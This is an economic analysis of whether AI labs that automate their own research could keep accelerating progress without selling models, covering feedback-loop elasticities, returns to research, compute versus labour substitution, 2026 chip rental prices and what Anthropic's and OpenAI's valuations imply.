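A lab can get more research done by buying more chips or by finding algorithms that do more with the chips it has. If AIs doing the research improve algorithms fast enough, the lab's progress could keep speeding up without more chips or more spending on computing. But if each round of research needs more chips than the last, automating the researchers would increase that spending.

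Cunningham and colleagues call AI progress "self-sustaining acceleration" if it keeps speeding up with no growth in outside inputs such as human labour or bought compute. The model they used to separate narrow from broad capabilities also gives the conditions for this.

### How AI progress feeds on itself

The model begins with algorithmic efficiency, which is higher when training an AI model to a given level takes less computing power. By one simple measure, the training time needed to match GPT-2 fell by a factor of 700 between 2019, when GPT-2 was released, and 2026.

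Efficiency grows through research, but research gets harder as people use up the easy ideas. Suppose a lab's efficiency is 100 and rises by 5 a month, or 5 percent. Once it reaches 200, it has to rise by more than 10 a month for percentage growth to speed up. In industries from agriculture to semiconductors, after the technology has doubled, the same number of researchers adds well under twice as much as before, so percentage growth slows unless the industry keeps hiring.

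AI research may be different because better models help find better algorithms. Cunningham and colleagues call this the core feedback loop and calculate its strength by multiplying the elasticities along it. In an invented example, 1 percent more efficient algorithms make a model 0.4 percent more capable, and a 1 percent more capable model raises the lab's monthly improvement by 0.75 percent. A 1 percent gain in efficiency then raises monthly improvement by 0.3 percent (0.4 × 0.75).

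Researchers also build directly on existing algorithms. If that adds another 0.5 percent, the total is 0.8 percent. Growth speeds up only when the total is above 1 percent. At 0.8 percent, the lab that has doubled its efficiency to 200 adds about 8.7 a month, or 4.4 percent, which is a lower percentage rate than before.

The core loop's strength is easier to compare with other effects when expressed as a share of the shortfall that existing algorithms leave. In the example, existing algorithms supply 0.5 of the required 1. The core loop supplies another 0.3, which is 60 percent of the missing 0.5, so its strength is 0.6. A self-sustaining acceleration needs a strength of 1.

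### What customers add to the loop

So far we have assumed that the lab has a fixed number of chips. Cunningham and colleagues then add economic output, which can represent a whole economy's output or a single AI company's revenue. A lab whose core loop is too weak to sustain an acceleration by itself might keep accelerating as long as it has customers, because their money buys compute and data for the next model.

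The table continues the example. All the values are invented.

| A 1 percent increase in | raises | by, in percent |
|---|---|---|
| Model capability | Revenue | 0.5 |
| Training compute | Model capability | 0.4 |
| Data | Model capability | 0.1 |
| Compute for experiments | Monthly algorithmic improvement | 0.4 |
| Compute for running AI researchers | Monthly algorithmic improvement | 0.2 |

The model assumes that purchases of compute and data grow in step with revenue. If an AI system becomes 1 percent more capable, the lab gets 0.5 percent more revenue and buys 0.5 percent more training compute and data. These purchases raise capability by another 0.5 × (0.4 + 0.1), or 0.25 percent.

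Revenue also pays for research compute. A 1 percent gain in algorithmic efficiency raises capability by 0.4 percent and revenue by 0.2 percent. The resulting 0.2 percent increase in research compute raises the lab's monthly improvement by 0.2 × (0.4 + 0.2), or 0.12 percent. This covers 24 percent of the 0.5 percent shortfall.

| | With sales | Without sales |
|---|---|---|
| Core loop | 0.60 | 0.60 |
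| Revenue spent on training compute and data | 0.25 | 0 |
| Revenue spent on research compute | 0.24 | 0 |
| Total | 1.09 | 0.60 |

This lab would keep accelerating while it sold its models and would slow down once it stopped selling them. It could still buy chips from savings, but its purchases would no longer grow as its models improved. Moving chips from serving customers to research would help only once. In early 2026, Anthropic could have increased its research compute by at most about half this way. On the invented values, that would raise its monthly improvement by about 28 percent.

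Investors or a government could replace the missing revenue. Cunningham and colleagues note that output in their model can also represent a lab's whole budget, including money from investors. In the example, outside funding would have to grow by at least 0.41 percent for each 1 percent gain in capability to bring the total back to 1. A single large grant would not do that, because funding would have to rise each time the models improved. A lab that kept selling older models would lose only part of the revenue effect. If its revenue responded half as strongly to new capabilities, the total would be about 0.85.

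Nobody has yet estimated the revenue elasticities for a real lab, so we don't know whether sales would decide the outcome as they do here. If a lab's core loop were above 1, the lab could keep accelerating without customers, though it would go faster with them. Anthropic orders most of its compute so far ahead that, if it stopped selling, the lost revenue might not reduce its supply of chips for a year or more.

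*When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) studied the same kind of feedback across a whole economy, where higher output pays for more research. In its simulation, fully automating software research and 5 percent of the work in other sectors led within six years to a singularity, meaning growth without limit in a finite time. This suggests that an acceleration might depend on AI being useful outside the lab. But without customers, Anthropic's cash would last for only about a third of those six years, and a lab that withheld its models would benefit from the wider growth only if investors or a government shared some of the gains with it.

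### How strong the core loop is now

Cunningham and colleagues also made a rough estimate of the core loop from public data. They measured capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, in which Epoch AI combines the results of many tests into one score. They assumed that a 1 percent increase in research inputs produces a 1 percent increase in algorithmic efficiency, because both have roughly tripled every year. They also estimated that 1 percent more efficiency adds about 0.065 points to the index.

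For the loop to sustain itself, those 0.065 points have to make research 1 percent more productive, which comes to about 15 percent per point. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Opus 4.7, so Anthropic would have reached the threshold if switching to Opus 4.8 had made its research at least 15 percent more productive.

One estimate of how close labs are comes from comparing Opus 4.8 with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025 and scores 16 points lower. Studies from around that time did not show conclusively that AI made programmers faster. Anthropic's staff have since reported that Claude makes them about four times as productive. A fourfold increase over 16 points is about 9 percent per point, which gives the core loop a strength of roughly 0.6.

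The 9 percent depends heavily on a survey of Anthropic's staff about their own productivity, and Cunningham and colleagues think the staff very probably overstated it. If Claude only doubled their output, the figure would be about 4 percent. The survey also asked about Claude Mythos Preview, while the 16 points measure the gain to Opus 4.8. Making staff four times as productive would not quadruple research output, because experiments still need chips.

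But 9 percent is an average over more than a year, and the latest models may add more per point than the early ones did. Cunningham and colleagues think the effect is growing, because going from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers much more than going from GPT-1 to GPT-2. They don't rule out a self-sustaining acceleration in the near future.

The 15 percent threshold is just as uncertain. Another estimate, by Anson Ho of Epoch AI, is that algorithmic efficiency grows tenfold a year. If research inputs still tripled, the threshold would be about 7 percent, and the 9 percent estimate would already be above it. Research inputs may be growing faster too, which would push the threshold back up. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used to run internal coding models had grown 100-fold in six months. A lab could not safely give up its customers based on these numbers.

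Even a loop that passes the threshold may weaken later. AI might speed up only some parts of model training, such as the low-level code that runs on the chips. If that code runs at half its possible speed, AI can at most double its speed. A lab that withdrew from the market because its research was accelerating might, a year later, have used up the easy gains and have no sales to pay for more chips.

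### Progress on a fixed stock of chips

Eth and Davidson (2025) argue in *Will AI R&D automation cause a software intelligence explosion?* that fully automated research could bring extremely fast progress without more chips. Whether it does depends partly on the returns to research, which is the number of times efficiency doubles when total research doubles. If the returns are 1.2, doubling total research makes AI 2.3 times as efficient, so the lab can run 2.3 times as many AI researchers on the same chips. The next doubling requires twice as much research as the last, so the lab finishes it sooner and progress speeds up. If the returns are below 1, each doubling takes longer and progress slows down.

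In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, Tadepalli (2026) compares his estimate with earlier ones, including those by Tom Davidson and Thomas Houlden, by Ege Erdil and colleagues, and by Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill. The ranges in the table are of different statistical kinds, so they can be compared only roughly.

| Estimate | Field | Central value | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eth and Davidson | Several | None given | 1 to 4 |
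| Davidson and Houlden | Computer vision | 1.2 | 0.4 to 3.6 |
| Erdil and colleagues | Computer chess | 0.83 | 0.53 to 1.12 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Language models | 1.89 | 1.07 to 3.21 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Computer vision | 1.26 | 0.73 to 2.09 |
| Tadepalli | Mainly language models | 1.07 | 0.45 to 2.52 |

Most of the central values are above 1, but only Ho and Whitfill's range for language models lies entirely above it. The estimates also come from years when labs were adding compute quickly. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, warn that some gains credited to better software may have depended on that growth. If so, returns would be lower with a fixed supply of chips. But most estimates leave out improvements made after a model's initial training, so the true returns could be higher.

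Small differences in the returns matter a great deal to a lab with limited cash. Chan and colleagues, who include senior staff at OpenAI and Anthropic, averaged Ho and Whitfill's results for three fields. They calculated that progress would become ten times faster within about 17 months of full automation if returns stayed at that level and nothing else got in the way. With Tadepalli's 1.07, the same calculation gives five and a half to seven years. Without customers, Anthropic's cash would last for the 17 months but not for five and a half years.

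Tadepalli separates two kinds of progress that most estimates combine. AI has to learn to do more of the tasks in AI research, and each chip has to do more of that work. If AI only got more efficient, the tasks still left to humans would slow down the rest of the research. And as AI learned new tasks, the lab would have to spread the same chips over more work unless AI also got more efficient.

On his central estimates, AI is learning new tasks more than fast enough, at 3.45 against a minimum of 1, while efficiency only just passes at 1.07. To allow for uncertainty in his inputs, he then drew their values at random 200,000 times, and both conditions held in 49 percent of the draws. He stresses that this figure is not the probability of an acceleration, because the data are too noisy and too old to estimate that probability.

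Efficiency was the weaker of the two in 80 percent of the draws. In Tadepalli's equations, doubling the number of chips adds as much AI labour as doubling their efficiency. So a lab whose efficiency improved slightly too slowly could make up the difference by buying chips, but it would need someone to pay for them. His model also leaves out any shortage of compute for experiments and training, so it may make progress with a fixed number of chips look easier than it is.

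If a lab could speed up its research on the chips it already uses for research, it would need surprisingly little money. Anthropic's research and internal compute cost about $12 billion a year in early 2026. Its roughly $250 billion in cash would cover that for about 20 years if it had no other expenses. The lab could probably do without customers, provided it had not already promised to buy many more chips.

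### Whether AI researchers can replace experiments

Researchers usually have to test a new idea for training a model, and the tests need chips. If a lab ran a thousand times as many AI researchers but had no more chips for experiments, most of them might have to wait, or they might plan more carefully and learn more from each test. Economists call two inputs complements if more of one is little use without more of the other, and substitutes if more of one can make up for less of the other.

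In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) examined whether compute and labour are substitutes or complements in AI research. They collected figures on wages, staff numbers and compute at OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. They then estimated the elasticity of substitution, which is the percentage by which compute per employee rises when wages rise by 1 percent relative to the price of compute. Compute and labour are substitutes if the elasticity is above 1 and complements if it is below 1.

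The estimated elasticity of substitution between researchers and compute is 2.58 when compute is measured in ordinary units, which makes the two strong substitutes. The estimate falls to −0.10 when compute is measured by the number of experiments a lab could run at close to the size of its largest models. A negative value is impossible in the model, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero. At zero, extra researchers would achieve nothing without extra experiments.

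The results conflict because compute got cheaper while frontier models got much larger. If the price of compute falls by 90 percent while the largest training runs grow a hundredfold, an experiment at close to full size costs ten times as much as before. Over the period Whitfill and Wu studied, labs spent a growing share of their research money on compute rather than staff. This looks like substitution if we count units of compute, because labs were switching to something that had become cheaper. But experiments at close to full size had become more expensive, so if we count those instead, the growing share suggests that labs could not do without them.

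If compute and labour are substitutes, AI researchers can make up for a shortage of chips. A lab could then accelerate its progress with the chips it has, as long as the returns to research are high enough. It would still have to pay to run those chips, but its bill would not have to grow.

If computing power and research labor are complements, the number of experiments a lab can run limits how fast its research can go, however many AI researchers it has. Better algorithms don't remove this limit, because they reduce the computing power needed for experiments and for full training runs in the same proportion. Progress could then keep accelerating on a fixed stock of chips only if new ideas got easier to find over time, which Whitfill and Wu consider fairly implausible.

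The lab's bills would also grow. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute used to train leading models has grown four- to fivefold a year since 2010. A lab that followed this trend would have to increase its research compute at the same rate just to keep running the same number of near-frontier experiments. Unless the price of compute fell as quickly, the lab would need more money from customers or investors every year, even with no human researchers to pay.

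There are reasons to doubt both estimates. Whitfill and Wu had only 27 observations, each covering one company in one year. They had no direct figures for research compute, so they assumed that every lab always used a third as much compute for research as for training. They based this ratio on a single report about OpenAI in 2024. But Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that OpenAI used about 90 percent of its research and development compute that year on experiments and only 10 percent on final training runs.

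A wrong ratio would not matter if it stayed the same over time and between companies. Whitfill and Wu warn that if it varied, the estimate based on experiments could be badly wrong, because they in effect assumed that the number of experiments never changed. That estimate stayed close to or below zero in all their checks, but the assumption may explain why. The estimate based on ordinary units of compute was less stable, falling to 1.49 when they used only data from 2020 onwards and to 0.89, just low enough to indicate complements, when they calculated compute prices differently.

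Cunningham and colleagues, including Whitfill and Wu, call the findings inconclusive. They suggest that labs randomly assign teams different amounts of labour and compute and measure how much progress each team makes. A cheaper test would be to ask research managers how much faster their work would go with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both.

A lab would need fewer chips if small experiments reliably predicted the results of large ones. It could run a thousand tests at a thousandth of full size with the computing power needed for one full-size experiment. Chan and colleagues note that researchers can already predict some results from very small training runs, though a small test may be a poor guide to what works at the frontier. A single improvement in prediction would let a lab do more research with the same chips, but the chips would still limit it. For research to keep accelerating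 on a fixed supply of chips, AI researchers would have to keep improving at learning from small tests.

### When more chips or better algorithms stop helping

Even a lab with plenty of money might be unable to use an enormous number of AI researchers at once. Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, points out that some research steps have to wait for earlier ones. A million AI researchers would also have to avoid repeating one another's work and find ways to combine their results. Trammell still expects automation to speed up research greatly, but thinks we cannot estimate by how much from past data on returns, because no field has ever gained researchers so quickly.

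With twice as many chips, a lab could run twice as many experiments side by side, but each would take as long as before. To shorten an experiment whose steps must run in sequence, it would need faster chips. A lab that needed shorter experiments might spend less on expanding its data centres and more on replacing the chips inside them, so it would still need a regular income.

One early test suggests that labs can already reach a point where spending more on AI agents to do research brings little benefit. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, had AI agents try to speed up the training of NanoGPT, a small language model. The agents found some improvements cheaply, but their progress roughly levelled off after a few thousand dollars on a run. Human contributors kept finding improvements at about $2,500 for each 1 percent gain in speed. The agents' results come from a single run on one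 small problem, and better agents may get further.

A lab's AI researchers might find better algorithms that work only with more chips. Cunningham and colleagues cite work by Hans Gundlach and colleagues, who found that the algorithms used in initial training improved about 2.5-fold a year for the largest models but only 1.5-fold for small ones. Much of the progress in algorithms may therefore have depended on larger training runs.

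Cunningham and colleagues illustrate this with an extreme case, in which efficiency raises capability only until it equals the lab's training compute. A lab with 10 units of compute can raise its efficiency from 2 to 10 and its capability from 20 to 100. After that, better algorithms make no difference until the lab buys more chips, so it would need money from customers or investors to benefit from further discoveries.

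Researchers may also have found algorithms that suit large training runs because that was what their employers wanted. A lab that could not buy more chips would have a strong reason to look for algorithms that make better use of the chips it has, as university researchers already do to some extent. Frontier labs have had less reason to try while their chip supply kept growing, so their past progress is a poor guide to how much they would find if it stopped growing.

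## What computing power earns when sold and when spent on research

Forecasters who expect labs to stop selling their best models assume that an hour of compute will soon be worth much more when used for research than when sold. They may be right, but the lab would still have to pay for the hour, and renting chips became much more expensive in 2026.

### How a lab would divide its chips

Suppose a lab sells its last hour of compute for $3, but that hour would be worth $5 to it if used for research. The lab gains $2 by moving the hour to research. As it moves more hours, it has to turn away customers who pay more, and the experiments it adds are less promising. It should stop when the last hour is worth the same in both uses, perhaps $4.

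Automation would make computing time more valuable for research, so a lab that puts each hour to its most valuable use would shift more hours from customers to research. It would turn away the customers who pay least and keep those who pay most. It would stop selling entirely only if its least useful hour of research was worth more than its highest-paying customer would pay for that hour.

Free users would probably lose access first. Based on Tom's Hardware's estimates, turning them away in the first half of 2026 would have increased Anthropic's research compute by up to about a tenth. Anthropic would have lost no paying customers at first, but it would later have had fewer new subscribers, because some free users go on to subscribe.

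No lab can follow the rule exactly, because it doesn't know what every customer would pay. Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) reported in April that Anthropic's paying customers were running into usage limits and outages. When a lab rations its model like this, some customers would have paid more than the listed price. An expert interviewed in Scientific American's *What is the AI compute crunch* expected labs to respond to the shortage by raising prices, which would also increase what they earn from each hour of computing power they sell.

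22V Research (2026), which advises investors, expects the share of Anthropic's compute that earns money from customers to increase as demand for training frontier models stabilises. Automated research could easily make that forecast wrong, since it would give the lab a new use for the same chips.

### Research creates value, sales create cash

The rule treats $4 of research as equal to $4 of revenue, but a supplier does not. Even if a better algorithm might be worth billions of dollars in two years, the lab still has to pay its cloud company this month. In a shortage, suppliers can demand payment sooner. *The Great GPU Shortage*, from the chip-industry research firm SemiAnalysis, reports that smaller labs have agreed to pay more than 20 percent of some long contracts in advance.

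In an invented example, a lab has 100 units of compute that cost it $1 each, and customers pay $2 per unit. If the lab sells 50 units, it takes in $100, which covers its whole compute bill, and it has 50 units left for research. If it sells none, it has twice as much compute for research but must find $100 elsewhere.

Whether the extra research is worth $100 depends on how much the lab gains from progress. If a year of progress at the ordinary pace is worth $200, research has to go 50 percent faster to break even. If it is worth $400, 25 percent faster is enough. If it is worth only $100, research has to go twice as fast, and doubling the compute would achieve that only if nothing else limited the research.

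The invented elasticities used earlier for research compute add up to 0.6, so doubling that compute makes research about 52 percent faster. The lab should then stop selling only if a year of progress is worth more than about $190. This assumes the benefit arrives at once. If investors put up the $100, wait three years and want 15 percent a year, the rate Peterson uses in his main valuation, the lab will have to give them $152, and a year of progress would need to be worth nearly $300.

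A lab that could buy more chips at $1 would have no reason to turn customers away. It could keep selling 50 units, buy another 50 for research and need only $50 in outside funding, half as much as if it stopped selling. Moving chips from customers to research makes sense only when the lab can't buy enough chips or when new chips cost more than customers pay.

The table shows what happens to the lab's cash if the price of compute doubles.

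| Cost of a unit to the lab | Price customers pay | Lab sells 50 units | Lab sells none |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1 | $2 | Breaks even | Needs $100 |
| $2 | $2 | Needs $100 | Needs $200 |
| $2 | $4 | Breaks even | Needs $200 |
| $1, under an old contract | $4 | Has $100 left over | Needs $100 |

If customers still pay $2, the lab gives up the same $100 in sales by stopping, so its research still has to go 50 percent faster to make up for the loss. But it needs twice as much outside money. If the lab can pass the increase on to customers, it gives up $200 in sales by stopping. With a year of progress worth $200, its research would then have to go twice as fast.

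A lab with an old contract does best, because it can pay its $100 bill by selling 25 units and use the other 75 for research. Expensive compute therefore makes it harder for most labs to give up customers, but lets a lab that bought early do more research while covering its costs.

Anthropic has more room than most companies to use its computing power where it is most valuable rather than where it brings in the most cash. At the end of June, Google and Berkshire Hathaway were the only non-bank companies that held more cash than Anthropic, according to Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s financials are surprisingly strong*. Muppidi and Hirsch add that Anthropic earned more than $1 billion in interest on its cash in six months. That would have paid for about one month of its research and internal compute.

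### Ten dollars of research labour for one dollar of compute

In a 2025 interview, a former frontier-lab researcher told Field and colleagues that $100,000 of compute might replace $1 million of researchers' salaries. The figures were illustrative, but they are worth testing because the comparison with sales has changed a great deal since then. The table uses Anthropic's accounts to show what a dollar of compute brought in.

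| Measure | Revenue per dollar of compute |
|---|---|
| Serving paying customers, first half of 2025 | $1.14 |
| Serving paying customers, first half of 2026 | $6.84 |
| The same, after partner fees and marketing | about $5.50 |
| All compute, including research, second quarter of 2026 | $2.08 |
| All compute, including research, third quarter of 2026 | $1.72 |

In early 2025, a dollar of compute could provide ten dollars' worth of research labour or bring in slightly more than a dollar of sales, so research looked almost nine times as valuable. A year later, Anthropic would have given up about $5.50 for each dollar of compute it took from paying customers, after subtracting the partner fees and marketing costs it would have saved. On the researcher's figures, research was still worth more than sales, but less than twice as much.

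OpenAI's figures are less detailed. *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, by capefearadvisors, cites accounts leaked to the press showing that OpenAI took in $13.07 billion in 2025 and spent $34 billion, close to half of it with Microsoft, its largest compute supplier. OpenAI therefore earned about 80 cents of revenue for each dollar it paid Microsoft, although some of those payments were Microsoft's share of OpenAI's sales. Anthropic earned about 63 cents of revenue per dollar spent on infrastructure that year.

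These figures are all averages, but the allocation rule depends on what the last hour of compute earns. According to figures from Understanding AI and Sacra, Anthropic's revenue rose by about $5.4 billion between the second and third quarters of 2026, while its compute spending rose by about $4.3 billion. Each extra dollar of compute came with only $1.25 of extra revenue. If paying customers used the same share of the extra compute as they had in the first half of the year, each extra dollar spent on serving them brought in about $4.70, below the $6.84 average.

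Even $4.70 only approximates the value of the last hour sold. Anthropic rented much of the extra compute at short notice and high prices, and some of it may have gone to research that will bring in revenue later. On the other hand, a lab that turns customers away could sell another hour for more than it charges now.

The value of compute spent on research is even harder to measure. AI researchers need experiments, as do the people they replace. In *AI 2027*, the leading lab uses about four times as much compute for experiments as for running its AI researchers. At that ratio, a lab that spent $100,000 on running AI researchers would spend another $400,000 on experiments. The $500,000 total would cover work that used to cost $1.4 million, including salaries. That is $2.80 of research per dollar of compute, less than Anthropic gets from its customers.

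Nobody outside the labs can say which ratio is right. Cunningham and colleagues looked for data on the share of labs' research spending that goes to running AI models and found none. Salaries may also understate the value of research, because a lab hires people when it expects their discoveries to be worth more than their pay. The value of the research might therefore be much higher than $1 million. It might also be lower, if the lab already has more AI researchers than it can run experiments for.

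Using AI researchers saves a lab money only if it employs fewer people. A lab that replaces $1 million of salaries with $100,000 of compute has $900,000 more to spend on chips. If it keeps its staff and adds AI researchers, it gets more research but spends another $100,000.

### What compute cost in 2026

Rents for older AI chips rose, although investors had expected them to fall as Nvidia, the main supplier, brought out better chips. SemiAnalysis surveys more than 100 companies that rent chips or rent them out, and found that the price of a one-year contract for Nvidia's H100 rose from $1.70 an hour in October 2025 to $2.35 in March 2026. By then, customers had booked all the capacity due to come online before August or September. SemiAnalysis also arranges such rentals, so it may hear more from buyers who are struggling to find chips.

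Prices kept rising through the year. By April, newer Blackwell chips cost $4.08 an hour to rent, up 48 percent in 60 days, according to Tunguz's *The Beginning of Scarcity in AI* (2026). The later figures in the table come from EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) and its report on B200 and B300 prices in late November, except for Amazon's price, which comes from IntuitionLabs.

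| Date | Chip and kind of price | Dollars per hour |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | H100, one-year contract | 1.70 |
| March 2026 | H100, one-year contract | 2.35 |
| Mid-October 2026 | H100, completed rentals | 2.74 |
| Mid-October 2026 | H100, advertised, median | 3.53 |
| October 2026 | H100, prepaid block from Amazon | 5.97 |
| Late November 2026 | B200, implied price | 9.52 |
| Late November 2026 | B300, implied price | 10.85 |

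These prices aren't directly comparable, because large customers negotiate unlisted discounts and a prepaid block guarantees chips on a certain date. But other measures show the same trend. Asianet Newsable's *NVDA Stock Ticks Higher Overnight* cites data showing that rents for the H200, a later version of the H100, rose 160 percent from January 2026. Even the six-year-old A100 cost more than at the start of the year.

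One cause of the higher rents was the price of DRAM, the working memory in computers, which rose tenfold in a year, according to Blockworks' *Friday Charts*. SemiAnalysis explains that server makers raised their prices by more than the memory had cost them, and some cloud companies then delayed or cancelled new data centres because they no longer expected a good return. Customers therefore had to compete for the chips already running.

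Electricity was also scarce. Tech Brew's *The great compute crunch* (2026) quotes the head of one cloud company, who told the Wall Street Journal that "the power that’s available through 2026 is already all spoken for". Even a lab with plenty of money can't run chips without power, and new power supplies take years to build. Tunguz cites a Bank of America forecast that demand for compute will exceed supply through 2029.

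Amazon, Google and Microsoft increasingly saw Anthropic as a competitor and would not supply all the computing capacity it needed, according to Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic’s New Prospectus Shows Revenue Is Growing Fast*. Anthropic turned to other suppliers, including SpaceXAI, which sells it the use of Nvidia chips. Anthropic expects to pay SpaceXAI about $3.1 billion a month once all the capacity arrives in December 2026, according to the prospectus as quoted by Hindustan Times.

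At $3.1 billion a month, those chips would cost Anthropic $37 billion a year, or nearly half of its October run rate. Two months would cost slightly more than the minimum estimate of what Anthropic spent on research and internal compute in the first half of 2026. Anthropic could use all of the chips for research, but it would still have to find the money to pay for them each month until it cancelled.

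### Why automation could make compute more expensive

A company will pay for compute up to the value of the work the compute does. Suppose ten chips, rented for $3 an hour each, can do the work of a researcher who costs $300 an hour. A lab that rents them pays $30 an hour instead of $300. Other labs can make the same saving, so they all try to rent more chips. They could bid the rent up to $30 an hour per chip before people became the cheaper choice.

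The ten-to-one bargain might therefore disappear, because such a large saving would push up the price of compute. If rents rose tenfold, compute that used to cost $100,000 would cost $1 million, and chip owners would receive the saving that the lab had expected to keep. Only a lab with better models than its competitors, or with cheap compute under an old contract, would still gain.

SemiAnalysis similarly argues that ordinary AI tools return five to ten times what they cost, so rents for computing power could rise a lot before customers cut back. It bases this largely on its own experience, and few companies are as well placed to benefit from these tools as a firm that analyses data about AI. The survey of executives cited earlier found that AI had little effect on most firms' productivity.

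The ceiling could also come down. If AI researchers became plentiful, one more would be worth less, and the salaries of human researchers might fall too. Chip makers would respond to high prices by making more chips. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that the total supply of AI compute grows 3.3-fold a year. Rents rose in 2026 despite that growth, so demand must have grown even faster, but it might not keep outpacing supply once the shortages of memory and power ease.

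### Who gains from scarcity

Chip makers have gained most so far. Blockworks cites an estimate that semiconductor sales will reach $1.5 trillion in 2026, more than double the 2025 figure. SemiAnalysis expects the biggest gains among cloud companies to go to those with short contracts, which they can soon renew at higher prices, and those with many H100s already installed. Cloud companies that have borrowed heavily are at greater risk, and their shares fell sharply in the autumn as investors doubted that data centres would earn enough.

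A lab that owns its chips also gains, but the allocation rule still applies to it, because using a chip for research means giving up the rent someone else would have paid. The lab doesn't have to pay that rent in cash, though. Once its chips are paid off, it needs money only for electricity, staff and repairs, so it can put research before sales for much longer than a lab that rents.

At 2026 prices, buying chips looks attractive compared with renting them. Spheron's *NVIDIA H100 GPU Price 2026* (2026) lists a single H100 at $25,000 to $35,000 in July. Renting one around the clock at October's rate of $2.74 an hour costs about $24,000 a year, so a buyer would recover the price of a $30,000 chip in 15 months, compared with two years at the rent of a year earlier. Recovering the full cost takes longer because the buyer also needs a server, a building and electricity.

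Owning chips is risky because a better chip may arrive and rents may fall. A lab that rents by the month can then switch to the better chip, while an owner is left with the old one. Anthropic's long contracts give it some of an owner's protection against rising prices, but also most of an owner's risk.

Few stand-alone labs can pay for their own chips outright. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute* describes a loan arrangement that supplies Anthropic with some of its Google-designed chips. Investors led by funds that the investment firm Apollo manages committed to lend $34.5 billion, paid out in about 16 stages as the machines arrive. Anthropic's payments go towards repaying the loans, and the chip company Broadcom covers part of the loss if Anthropic defaults. Anthropic avoids paying for everything at the start, but it still needs regular cash to keep up the payments.

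Anthropic also plans to set up its own data centres, as Forlini (2026) reports in *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*. Hindustan Times adds that Anthropic has taken a 20-year lease on a site in Kentucky and is designing its own chips. Having its own data centres and chips would make it less dependent on cloud companies that compete with it. Google DeepMind already has that advantage because Alphabet owns data centres and designs chips.

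### The falling cost of capability

The cost per answer can fall even as the rent per chip rises. SemiAnalysis' *AI Value Capture* claims that Blackwell chips can now produce 30 times as many tokens per second as the previous generation did a year ago. A B200 cost 5.6 times as much per hour in November 2026 as an H100 had under a one-year contract in October 2025. With the full thirtyfold improvement, a lab would pay about 80 percent less per token. Few tasks are likely to improve that much, but even a tenfold improvement would cut the cost per token by nearly half.

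22V Research expects the next generation of chips to produce many more tokens from the same electricity, which matters when power is scarce. It thinks Anthropic could then charge less per token and still earn higher margins. Better models also help, and Anthropic claims that Opus 5.5, released in September, costs about 40 percent less per task than Opus 5 because it has a lower price and is more efficient. Anthropic says this did not reduce its margins.

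If this continues, a lab could run the same number of equally good AI researchers for less money every year, so it would need less from customers and investors, whatever happened to chip rents. Older chips could also become cheap again. In Sarı's *Cloud GPU Rental Price Index*, the median advertised rent for the oldest group of chips fell from $1.77 an hour in October 2024 to $1.06 in November 2026, while the newest group rose from $2.12 to $5.45.

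But labs and their customers have usually spent such savings on more AI. Galaxy's *Inference Market (and Micro) Structure* reports that the number of tokens passing through OpenRouter, a service that connects customers to many different models, has grown 125-fold since January 2025. A lab whose tokens cost 80 percent less can run five times as many AI researchers for the same money. If its rivals do that, it will probably do the same, and its compute bill will be as large as before.

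## Whether investors would fund a lab that stops selling

A lab that kept its best model for research would still have to pay for compute, and without customers it would need investors to provide nearly all the money. They might agree, because a share in the company that ends up with the best AI could be worth far more than a few years of lost sales. But they might refuse, because sales are their best evidence that anyone will pay for what the lab makes. Their decision would depend largely on when they expect to get their money back, and the prices they have already paid give a rough idea of that.

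### What the labs' valuations assume

In spring 2026, investors paid prices that valued OpenAI at $852 billion and Anthropic at $965 billion. Peterson worked backwards from those valuations to calculate how much revenue each company would need in its tenth year to justify them.

His formula finds the year-ten revenue at which the value today of all future cash equals the price investors paid. It assumes that revenue grows by the same percentage every year. It multiplies each year's revenue by the cash margin, the share left after operating costs, taxes and investment. In the main case the margin rises evenly from minus 10 percent to 25 percent. Later cash counts for less because investors want a return for waiting. At a return of 15 percent a year, $100 that arrives in ten years is worth about $25 today. The formula also counts all the cash after year ten, which it assumes will grow by 2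 percent a year indefinitely.

| Return investors want | Final cash margin | OpenAI | Anthropic | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15% | 25% | $1.32 trillion | $1.47 trillion | $2.79 trillion |
| 15% | 40% | $797 billion | $879 billion | $1.68 trillion |
| 10% | 25% | $571 billion | $638 billion | $1.21 trillion |
| 10% | 40% | $347 billion | $386 billion | $733 billion |

In the main case, OpenAI's revenue has to grow by 49 percent a year for ten years and Anthropic's by 41 percent. Under the most favorable assumptions, they need 31 and 23 percent. If the world spent $5 trillion on AI software and services in 2036, a figure Peterson chose only as an illustration, the two labs together would need 56 percent of it in the main case and 15 percent under the most favorable assumptions.

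About three quarters of the value in the main case comes from cash received after year ten. The first five years contribute less than 1 percent of Anthropic's value, because the company is assumed to lose money at first and then make little. So investors are already paying for profits in the distant future, and a lab could tell them that a few years without sales hardly matter.

### What a break in sales would cost

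That argument holds only if the lab is just as strong when it starts selling again. The table applies Peterson's formula and main assumptions to a case he did not calculate, in which Anthropic sells nothing for five years. The lower cost, $12 billion a year, is what Anthropic was spending on research and internal compute in early 2026. The higher cost, $105 billion a year, is the average of its compute commitments to the end of 2030.

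| Sales in the first five years | Yearly costs without sales | Sales after that | Revenue needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| As usual | | As usual | $1.47 trillion in year 10 |
| None | $12 billion | As high as if they had never stopped | $1.55 trillion in year 10 |
| None | $105 billion | As high as if they had never stopped | $2.04 trillion in year 10 |
| None | $12 billion | Grow from the 2026 level over ten years | $3.15 trillion in year 15 |

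In the second row, five years without customers raise the revenue Anthropic needs by only 5 percent, but its sales would have to jump from nothing to about $380 billion in the sixth year. By then its former customers would have spent five years building their businesses around other companies' models.

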